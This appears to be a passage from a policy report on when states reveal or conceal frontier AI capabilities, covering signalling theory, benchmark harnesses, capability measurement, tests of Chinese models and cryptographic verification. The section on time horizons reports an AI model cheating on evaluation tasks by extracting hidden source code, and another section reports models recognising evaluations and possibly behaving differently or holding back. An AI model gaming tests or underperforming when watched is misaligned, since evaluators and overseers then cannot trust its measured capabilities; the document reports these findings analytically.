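Hidden weapons also tend to be expensive and poorly understood by the people who have to use them. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of how states reveal and conceal weapons during long rivalries, gives the example of the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that the French army developed in the 1860s. The army kept the gun so secret that its soldiers had little chance to learn how best to use it, and it then made hardly any difference in the Franco-Prussian War. A government that kept its best AI from most of its officers could make the same mistake.

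Secrecy can also leave a government unable to decide what to reveal. Green and Long describe how the United States divides its most sensitive programmes into compartments, each open to a small number of people. Even in classified war games, many players know only that the secret weapons supposedly exist and will work. One American wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". The few officials who know about all the programmes are senior and very busy, so those choosing what to show a rival in a crisis may not know every capability their government has.

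A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, which is the most obvious drawback of concealment. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, which Mahnken compares to the automatic Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, but for some time failed to tell its adversaries about it. The US Air Force, by contrast, declassified the existence of a group of satellites that monitor other satellites in high orbit, partly to discourage attacks on American spacecraft.

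Mahnken's criteria for disclosure include how quickly a rival could respond and how much effort that would take, which overlap with Green and Long's conditions. He adds that the rival's bureaucracy may react in ways that a purely technical assessment would miss. He also notes that a disclosure matters only if the rival thinks the weapon would change the military balance. Another of his criteria is how soon the disclosing state could take the next step. A country with a better system nearly ready loses less by revealing its current one. This may often apply to frontier AI, since developers keep replacing their best models.

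Besides making rivals believe the truth, Mahnken wants the United States to consider hinting at weapons that do not exist, and revealing abandoned projects so that rivals waste money countering them. These tactics could work for a while, but they make honest signalling harder. A rival that has paid to counter an imaginary weapon has good reason to doubt the next disclosure, including one meant to prevent a war.

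### Three reasons to reveal during a crisis

Jensen and colleagues' CSIS report is unusual in covering when a state should reveal a secret weapon after a crisis has begun. It derives three uses from a formal model of an aggressor and a defender.

| Use | What the disclosure is for | Conditions | Example in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | To replace a more direct show of force | The revealing state is much stronger, and the rival notices the display and revises its estimate | The United States, if confident of its advantage, responds to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan |
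| Reduce risk | To make a reckless rival reconsider | The two sides are about equally strong, and the revealing state understands the rival's leaders and their relations with the military | The same blockade, if Chinese leaders are gambling because they fear a loss |
| Compensate | To offset poor performance in another war | Other states are revising their view of the military balance | Russia displays new weapons after setbacks in Ukraine |

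The main text of the report describes the model without equations. It explains the reasoning behind each use, but a reader cannot check from it how the conclusions follow from the assumptions, or how large an imbalance of power the first use requires. The examples, which are hypothetical or current cases, illustrate the model but do not test it.

Substitution is the easiest of the three to defend, because the revealing state is stronger than its rival thinks and evidence of this may spare both a war. Jensen and colleagues stress that the rival has to see and understand the evidence, so the state needs to know how the rival collects intelligence and should accompany the display with diplomacy. They do not recommend substitution between states of similar strength. Between the United States and China, it would probably apply only if the hidden AI system itself created a large advantage.

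Reducing risk depends on an assumption the report takes from prospect theory, that people accept larger risks when they believe they are losing. A display of strength is supposed to make a leader in that position reconsider. But a leader who already fears defeat may see the new weapon as proof that the position is getting worse, and take even larger risks. This is why the report calls for so much knowledge of the rival's leadership, which an outside government may not be able to get.

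Compensation can also make a signal less credible. The report predicts that Russia will be more likely than the United States to show off new weapons in the coming years, because its performance in Ukraine has damaged its reputation. If Western analysts expect this too, they may discount a new Russian weapon as a sign of embarrassment. Russia would then need much better evidence to convince them than a state without setbacks would. The same would apply to a government that announced an AI breakthrough just after a military failure.

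Mahnken doubts that a crisis is a good time to reveal a capability. He thinks disclosure works better in peacetime, because a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political motives driving a conflict. Jensen and colleagues recognise that a rushed disclosure could cause escalation or give the rival time to develop countermeasures. The danger of countermeasures depends partly on how long the crisis lasts. A navy cannot build quieter submarines in two weeks, so a secret method of tracking them might keep working long enough after disclosure to influence the talks. But engineers may be able to fix a software flaw in that time.

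### Why a strong state may look weak

Jensen and colleagues explain why a strong state might reveal its strength. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) uses China's entry into the Korean War to explain why a strong state might conceal its strength.

By late September 1950, United Nations forces under American command had routed the North Korean army, and Washington had to decide whether to cross the 38th parallel. American officials concluded that China was very unlikely to intervene, partly because they saw few preparations for war. China had not sent large numbers of troops across the Yalu River into Korea, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It had issued propaganda and sent somewhat contradictory warnings through a diplomatic channel that the Americans were known to distrust.

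As late as November, the American command in the Far East estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 United Nations troops. In fact, more than 300,000 Chinese soldiers were in North Korea. They had marched over mountain roads under orders to hide from aircraft, and officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed. General Douglas MacArthur, the United Nations commander, launched an offensive on November 24, and a massive Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

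The secrecy gave China a great military advantage, but it also made its threats easy to dismiss. Schelling found this puzzling, because an early and conspicuous Chinese deployment might have persuaded the United Nations forces to stop. Slantchev argues that the value of fighting depends on what the enemy does after talks fail, which depends on what it learned during them. If the Americans had seen the Chinese armies, they might have halted, but they might also have bombed the armies on the roads and sent reinforcements. A strong state therefore wants its rival to think it is strong while they bargain, but weak if they go on to fight. In Slantchev's model, a strong state sometimes resolves this dilemma by making the modest demand that a weak state would make.

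A simplified version of the dispute between A and B shows when revealing a capability is worthwhile. Suppose A's system gives it a 0.80 chance of winning if B is unprepared but only 0.65 if B knows about the system and prepares. War is then worth 70 to A with surprise and 55 without it. If A hides the system and demands 70, the most B would concede to an ordinary opponent, it can expect 70 whether B accepts or fights. If A reveals the system, it can demand 75, but it will get only 55 if B refuses. Revealing the system therefore gains A 5 points if B gives way and loses 15 if B refuses, so A should do it only if B is more than 75 percent likely to give way.

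The example also helps explain the difference between Slantchev and Jensen and colleagues. A state should reveal its strength if the rival will probably back down and surprise would add little in a war. It should conceal its strength if surprise matters a great deal or the rival will probably fight anyway. Slantchev acknowledges that feigned weakness requires specific incentives. Some historians of the Korean case think Washington mistakenly ignored credible Chinese threats, while others think China wanted to fight. Slantchev disagrees with both explanations.

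If Slantchev is right, the absence of a costly signal is poor evidence of weakness. In 1950 the United States wrongly assumed that a serious opponent would have made its preparations visible. That assumption would be even less safe with an AI-assisted cyber attack, which requires no troop movements.

### Applying the two conditions to AI

Under Green and Long's conditions, whether to reveal or conceal an AI capability depends on the capability. The table applies the conditions to four examples. This extends their argument, which was about other weapons.

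| AI capability | Could the owner replace it? | How could a rival respond? | What the conditions favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of one software flaw | Only if it knows of others | Repair the flaw | Concealing it |
| General skill at finding flaws | Probably, with a later model | Strengthen its networks or build a similar model | Revealing the skill but not the flaws |
| A system for locating submarines | Probably not | Build quieter submarines or change where they operate | Concealing it |
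| Faster planning and intelligence analysis | Often, with another model | Copy it, since there is little to repair | Revealing it, if copying is slow |

A single software flaw resembles CANOPY WING, because the rival can fix it once a demonstration reveals it. But a state whose AI finds flaws quickly might have a thousand usable ones. It could show its rival one and keep nearly all of its advantage, and the rival would have evidence that at least one attack would have worked. AI could therefore reduce how much a state gives up by sending this kind of signal.

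The same technology also helps the defender. A rival with a similar model could search its own software after such a demonstration and repair many of the remaining flaws before anyone used them. Whether AI favours disclosure thus depends on whether the state can find new flaws faster than its rival can repair old ones, and an AI lead would help with both tasks.

A model's general skill, such as programming, is harder to neutralise because a rival cannot remove it by repairing its own systems. The rival can, however, imitate the model, for example through *distillation*, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. In a 2026 memo reported by the Los Angeles Times, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused Chinese actors of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. The memo did not claim that Beijing had endorsed this. Distillation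 requires access to a model's answers, so a state or company can describe what a model does and limit copying by restricting who may use it. The announcement alone may still encourage imitation, because competitors learn from it that the goal is achievable.

Fast progress also reduces the value of keeping a general capability secret. If rivals are likely to catch up within months, hiding a model preserves its advantage only until then, and the owner may decide to use the lead for bargaining while it lasts. A lead that depends on secret data or a specialised military system could last much longer, so the owner has more to lose from disclosing it.

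### Claude Mythos Preview as a disclosure

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws for vetted partners in 2026, is the closest public example of a frontier capability that affected relations between rivals. But a company disclosed it, and seeing the disclosure as a signal from the United States to China is an interpretation. Anthropic had its own reasons to describe the model's power and restrict access, including safety and its commercial reputation.

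The disclosure roughly followed the approach Holmes recommends. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos could do but withheld the model from the general public. Withholding a product is not strong evidence that it is powerful, since a company with a disappointing model would lose little by keeping it off the market. The partners' experience is better evidence, because they could check whether the reported flaws were real and had an interest in knowing. However, finding flaws in the partners' own products is not the same as attacking a rival's networks.

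Both governments nevertheless took notice. The Los Angeles Times reported that people across industry and government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, and that shared alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, said the Trump administration had shown little interest in such talks until the preceding few weeks. The disclosure seems to have changed beliefs in the company's own government as well as the rival's. Theories of signalling that treat each state as a single actor tend to leave out this domestic effect.

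Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". His account is second-hand, and technologists may not share their government's view. They could also believe that the United States is ahead in AI without believing that Beijing should concede anything in a particular dispute.

American observers disagree about how to read China's apparent weakness. Chinese policy emphasises practical applications of AI over the pursuit of human-level general intelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, described the suspicion in Washington that this might be "a fake out" for a secret programme hidden in the mountains. Remler thinks China has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. The Los Angeles Times adds that Beijing has a record of presenting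 itself as the weaker party to win better terms in negotiations, a different motive from the battlefield surprise in Slantchev's model. A real shortage of computing power and successfully feigned weakness could look much the same from Washington, and American observers could not tell which it was from Chinese statements alone.

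## Why AI capability is hard to measure and to observe

American officials cannot easily tell whether China's AI is weak or only looks weak, because they see it from outside. But Chinese officials may not know exactly how strong it is either. In Fearon's model, each state knows its own strength and only its rival has to guess. The owner of a frontier AI model also has to guess, because what it can do depends on how people use it, and nobody can test every use. Most of the evidence for this comes from published tests of commercial models. These tests are more direct evidence than theory or Cold War analogy, but none involved a military system in use.

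### Elicitation and harnesses

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Testers may rewrite the instructions, let the model reason for longer or give it more attempts. Much of the work goes into the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. A model by itself only produces text, so to break into a network it needs a harness to pass its commands to a computer, return the results and keep a record of what it has tried.

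OpenAI learned how much a harness matters when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. The test consists of simple games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Humans can solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the low score puzzled the company because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Its engineers found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When the engineers let the model keep its reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, its score on the public set of games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

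OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

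| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7 percent run cost about $26,000.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Neither harness gives the single correct score, but a government that fears a cyber attack should care more about the higher one, since an attacker would use the best harness available.

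Outsiders can easily mistake gains from a harness for gains from the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed a score of 99.9 percent. Many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this comparison. With both models on the Standard harness, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large.

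A high score supports a *lower-bound claim*, that an AI can do at least this much, but a low score only weakly supports an *upper-bound claim*, that it can do no more, because someone may later build a better harness. Before its engineers examined the harness, OpenAI could have sincerely told a foreign government that GPT-5.6 Sol was hopeless at such games, and been wrong. This is especially a problem for a state trying to reassure its rival, because the rival wants to know the most the AI can do, and the state may not know that itself.

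### One model, three time horizons

Even with a fixed harness, a result can depend on what the testers count as success. METR, which tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

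| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. A horizon of 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from half a day to well over a year of continuous work.

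Whether to count cheating on a test as failure depends on the purpose of the measurement. A company that wants software written to order should count it as failure. A military planner might be more impressed, because finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is close to what an attacker does to a network. But the planner would also have to worry that a model that cheats on a test would ignore orders in an operation.

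Based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. A foreign government might discount this conclusion because OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it also advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

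Disagreement over such results could prevent a settlement even if neither side has any secrets. If a government believes the highest estimate of its own model's capability and its rival believes the lowest, they may find no terms that both accept, and sharing the test report again will not help.

### When a model recognises a test

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. In October 2026, after running 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the Beijing-based safety group Fangcun AI cautioned that the model often appeared to know it was being evaluated, so it might act differently in normal use (Geo News, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). Fangcun was testing safety, but the same problem could affect capability tests. If a model holds back during a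 test, its owner will underestimate it.

A model trained on a test's questions may score well without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the American company Scale AI explains that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The usual solution is to keep the questions secret. This makes the result more accurate but less useful as a signal, because a rival cannot examine the questions and has to trust whoever wrote them.

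### From a test score to a military effect

A government that knows exactly how its model scores on a test still has to work out what the score means for a war. The most relevant public tests measure how well models carry out cyber attacks. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), run many of them. One of their tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

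In July 2026, the two institutes tried this on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. But the simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run real one. It has no active defenders or defensive software, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers built in a route to the goal. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

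A success rate of one in ten could be alarming or nearly useless, depending on the operation. A state that tries to break into ten similar networks, with an independent chance at each, has a 65 percent chance of getting into at least one. If it must disable one particular air-defence network on the night of an attack, its chance is only 10 percent, and a failed attempt may warn the defenders.

Small differences in reliability can also matter a great deal in a long operation. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model gets one try at each, and any failure ends the attack. A model that succeeds at 98 percent of steps will complete 52 percent of its attacks, while one that succeeds at 95 percent will complete only 19 percent. The two models would score almost the same on a test of individual steps.

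A test score does not show whether an attack would achieve anything. Other forces must be ready to exploit the disruption before the defender restores its systems, and the defender may have backups the attacker doesn't know about.

### What chips and data centres reveal

A rival usually cannot test the other side's best models itself, so it has to look for outward signs of what they can do. One proposal is to deter states from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, which requires states to see each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) therefore examines these signs, and calls computing power, chips and data centres the "big three".

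Chips limit how large a model a state can train and how many copies it can run at once. If a rival has few advanced chips, an observer can reasonably doubt that it could attack thousands of networks at the same time, however skilled its model is. It is harder to tell what the chips are for. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts notice China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. They could also make the opposite mistake and miss an important new model design because it needs no unusual number of chips.

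Counting the chips inside a country can also leave out part of its computing power. Chinese developers have rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). By November 2026, tighter American rules were restricting this practice and had allegedly led the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) to delay new models.

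Even an observer who knew how much computing power went into training a model could misjudge how good it was. For years, each of OpenAI's main models was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so a bigger training run was a fair sign of a better model. GPT-5 broke this pattern in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that the model's final training run used less computing power than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on *post-training*, the later stage in which developers refine what a model has learned from its initial mass of data, so an analyst waiting for a record-breaking training run would have had no warning of GPT-5.

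A rival that sees a large data centre at work does not know whether it is training one powerful model, testing hundreds of small ideas or answering customers' questions. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving customers, according to media reports that Epoch AI analysed. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more computing power to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI cites projections that its spending on computing for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

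Better algorithms add to the uncertainty because they let a developer do more with the same chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about five to 14 months. Over two years, a 14-month halving time would make the same chips about 3.3 times as productive, and a five-month halving time would make them about 28 times as productive. An analyst who knew a rival's computing power exactly would therefore still face estimates that differ more than eightfold. These figures also describe the field as a whole, and a rival that keeps its best methods secret may be well ahead of the average.

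A country's electricity supply is easier to measure but less informative. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which some American observers regard as a decisive advantage in AI. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity and that abundant power cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips. The power supply of a single data centre is a better clue because it limits how many chips can run there, but it does not reveal what they are running.

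### Publications, people and espionage

Scientific publications can reveal new methods and, occasionally, the existence of a model that outsiders cannot use. In May 2026, OpenAI shared a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. It had discovered the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. In August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which each result solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one.

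A correct proof is much like an index in Jervis's sense. Any competent mathematician can check it. A company could pass off a human's proof as its model's work, but it would struggle to do this for one long-standing problem after another. After the May disproof, a rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI probably had a stronger mathematical model than the ones it was selling. The rival could not tell from the successes alone how often the model had failed, or how well its skill would carry over to warfare.

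Companies also choose what to publish and when. If a laboratory stops publishing, it may have made a breakthrough, or it may have nothing to report.

Analysts can also misread the movement of researchers between countries. The return of a few prominent scientists from the United States has helped convince some Americans that China is gaining an advantage in talent. But Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Workforce size is also an unreliable measure of capability. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, yet it had already produced a model that alarmed Washington.

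Espionage can uncover what a company or government keeps secret, such as an unreleased model, its test results or a plan to use it. AI Frontiers argues that China has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. Intelligence agencies in both countries have to watch many laboratories, and progress may be too fast for them to keep up. A state that expects spies can also plant false information to make its AI look less advanced. The target may be unable to tell whether an intruder wants to monitor its model or steal it.

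A spy who learned everything an AI system's owner knows about its capability would still be as uncertain as the owner. For example, a spy who stole METR's results on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication would have had three estimates of the model's time horizon and no good way to choose between them.

### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that showed China could challenge the American lead and that was cheaper than similar American models. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), it was the first Chinese model to upend global stock markets. AI Frontiers quotes The Cipher Brief's account that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations, along with many leading American developers, "professed to have been surprised". American restrictions had denied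 China some of the most advanced chips, so observers who judged its progress by its hardware had little reason to expect such a model. DeepSeek partly credited better algorithms, which are much harder to see from outside than hardware.

Some of the evidence had been public since December 2024, when DeepSeek published its technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. In the report, DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed in the journal *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. Both figures cover the computing time for particular training runs, not the company's chips, salaries or failed attempts. OpenAI's heavy use of computing power for experiments suggests that such figures can omit a lot, although DeepSeek may have divided its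 resources differently.

The same month, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, security, adoption and even cost. Observers who had concluded from the $5.6 million figure that China could now match the frontier for almost nothing had overcorrected. After giving DeepSeek too little attention, they mistook the price of one training run for the price of building a leading AI company. Qian thinks the "DeepSeek shock" still affects how Americans judge China, long after tests showed that DeepSeek's models were behind.

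### Government tests of Chinese models

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Foreign governments therefore have an unusual chance to test a rival country's models on their own computers, with their own questions. Such tests are much better evidence of capability than a count of chips, but the results still depend on which test is used.

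CAISI (2026) tested one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks that it had committed to in advance, covering cyber operations, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Some of the questions were not public. On these benchmarks, V4 performed like GPT-5, an American model about eight months old. DeepSeek acknowledged a larger gap in its technical paper than its chosen benchmarks suggested, about three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes.

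To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing, *item response theory*, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. If model *i* has ability θ<sub>i</sub> and task *j* has difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, the model's chance of success is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were about 12 times V4's.

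This difference looks larger on some tasks than on others. If V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance. But on an easy problem that V4 solves 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds only slightly more often, at more than 99 percent. CAISI's results have this pattern. On PortBench, a private programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 scored 44 percent, but on one set of competition mathematics GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent and V4 scored 97 percent.

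A gap in percentage points can therefore look small when the gap in ability is large. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Those scores are consistent with DeepSeek being several months behind, unless a lead of that length normally produces a much larger difference on that test.

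Estimates of cyber capability differ somewhat less. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) separately found that GLM-5.2 was similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Both institutes found that GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model until July.

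Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index of AI models soon after its release, according to The Korea Times. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported on July 20 that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Three days later, UK AISI and CAISI published tests of its hacking skills that gave a very different impression. In ExploitBench, a model receives known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and tries to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

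The difference was greatest for the most serious attacks, which let an intruder run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved none in 41 attempts, against an average of 20 for the leading American models. In The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The analysts may have been right about its general ability, but a general ranking would have badly misled a government worried about cyber attacks. Kimi K3 had also fallen to ninth in that ranking by mid-September, as American companies released new models.

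These tests probably understate what a determined state could do with the same models. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and believes it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI used a standard harness and fixed limits on how much text a model could process, which makes the comparison between models fair, but an attacker would not work this way. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is also less certain than those for other models because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

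A more basic limitation is that the institutes can test only what Chinese companies release. The results are a lower bound on China's capability, because a company or the military may have something better.

Current scores may also be a poor guide to future progress if Chinese models owe much of their skill to American ones. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to this practice. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny the accusation. If it is true, China's progress depends partly on access that American companies can restrict. Tom's Hardware reported in November that such restrictions, together with the tighter rules on chips, might widen the gap to about nine months.

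China has a harder time testing American models than the United States has testing Chinese ones. The strongest American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only on terms set by the developer, and the public versions have safeguards against misuse. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those safeguards switched off to find out the most they could do, but Chinese testers cannot repeat these tests. Unless the two countries agree on a sealed or cryptographic test, Beijing has to decide whether to believe the British and American governments about how well American AI can attack a network.

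## How a capability could be verified without handing it over

A government could prove what its AI can do by letting a rival's engineers use it, but they might copy the model or learn how to defend against it. Most proposals for avoiding this involve a test that reveals little beyond its result. One convincing performance can prove that the state's capability reaches at least a certain level, but showing that it goes no higher requires evidence that the state has not hidden a better model or a better way of using the model it showed.

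The evidence here is mainly engineering proposals and mathematics. The main practical example is a set of cryptographic commitments that Anthropic published in April 2026, but these were addressed to software users and security experts, not to a hostile government.

### Challenges set by the rival

In a sealed challenge, the rival or a neutral party writes problems that the sender has never seen, and the sender's AI has a fixed time to solve them. The best problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Examples in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) include designing shaped explosive charges and finding new ways to detect undersea vehicles. Many software flaws are also hard to find but easy to confirm, because an expert can run the attack and see whether the program crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini,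 Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent the developers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and that all of them were real.

In a cyber operations challenge, the rival might build 30 small networks, hide a random password in each, and give a neutral party the list so that the rival cannot change the passwords later. The sender gets access to the networks at an agreed hour and must return the passwords before a deadline. If the sender returns all 30, the rival can be about 95 percent confident that the AI can break into at least 90 percent of such networks. An AI with a lower success rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score (0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.04), provided the attempts are independent.

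If the networks are on the rival's computers, the rival can record every step of the attack and learn the method. If the sender runs copies on its own computers, it reveals only the passwords, but the rival cannot see whether humans are helping the AI.

A tight deadline makes human help harder to arrange. Suppose each network would take an expert 20 hours, as the simulated company network in the British and American tests would. The 30 networks would then take 600 hours of expert work, so finishing in four hours would require at least 150 experts. Even they might fail, because many steps of an attack have to be done in order. Secret human help would lead a rival to overestimate how many networks the state could attack at once, because a state can copy a model much more easily than it can train experts. A rival that fears an attack next week, however, may not care whether 150 experts or an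 AI would carry it out.

The rules also need to limit the number of attempts. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. But Anthropic made about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Someone who saw only the successful run would have badly underestimated the work involved.

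The test problems must be new, because a model may rely on published solutions to old ones. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to attack publicly known flaws in Linux, the model in a few cases referred to instructions that others had already published. A dishonest rival could include among the problems a copy of a real system that it wants to break into, and so get a working attack from the sender. It could also set an impossible problem and announce that the sender had failed, so the neutral party should check beforehand that every problem has a solution.

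A sender that chooses its own problem can hide its failures, although a difficult success may still be persuasive. For example, Anthropic used the model Mythos Preview to develop an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. It consulted academics to confirm its findings and sent the attack to HAWK's designers before publishing it. Experts can check such an attack without access to the model, but publishing it also lets the designers respond.

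### Publishing a hash now and the evidence later

A state can prove that it had a document on a certain date without showing the document until later. On that date, it publishes a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a public formula calculates from the document. With a good formula, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document, or find a different document with the same hash. When the state releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. If the document is short enough to guess, the state should add a long random number before calculating the hash, so that the rival can't try likely sentences until one matches.

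Anthropic used this method when it announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It could not describe most of the flaws the model had found, because over 99 percent of them had not yet been fixed. Carlini and colleagues therefore published 15 hashes of undisclosed reports and working attacks on targets including web browsers, Linux, cryptography libraries and a smartphone lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

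The hashes took almost no effort to produce and revealed almost nothing about the flaws, but at the time they also proved very little. According to a footnote, the hashed files could have been empty. Until a company opens its hashes, the only reason to believe them is that the company will look dishonest if it later fails to open them. This is a tied-hands cost, and a bluffing government might accept it if it expected the crisis to end before the deadline.

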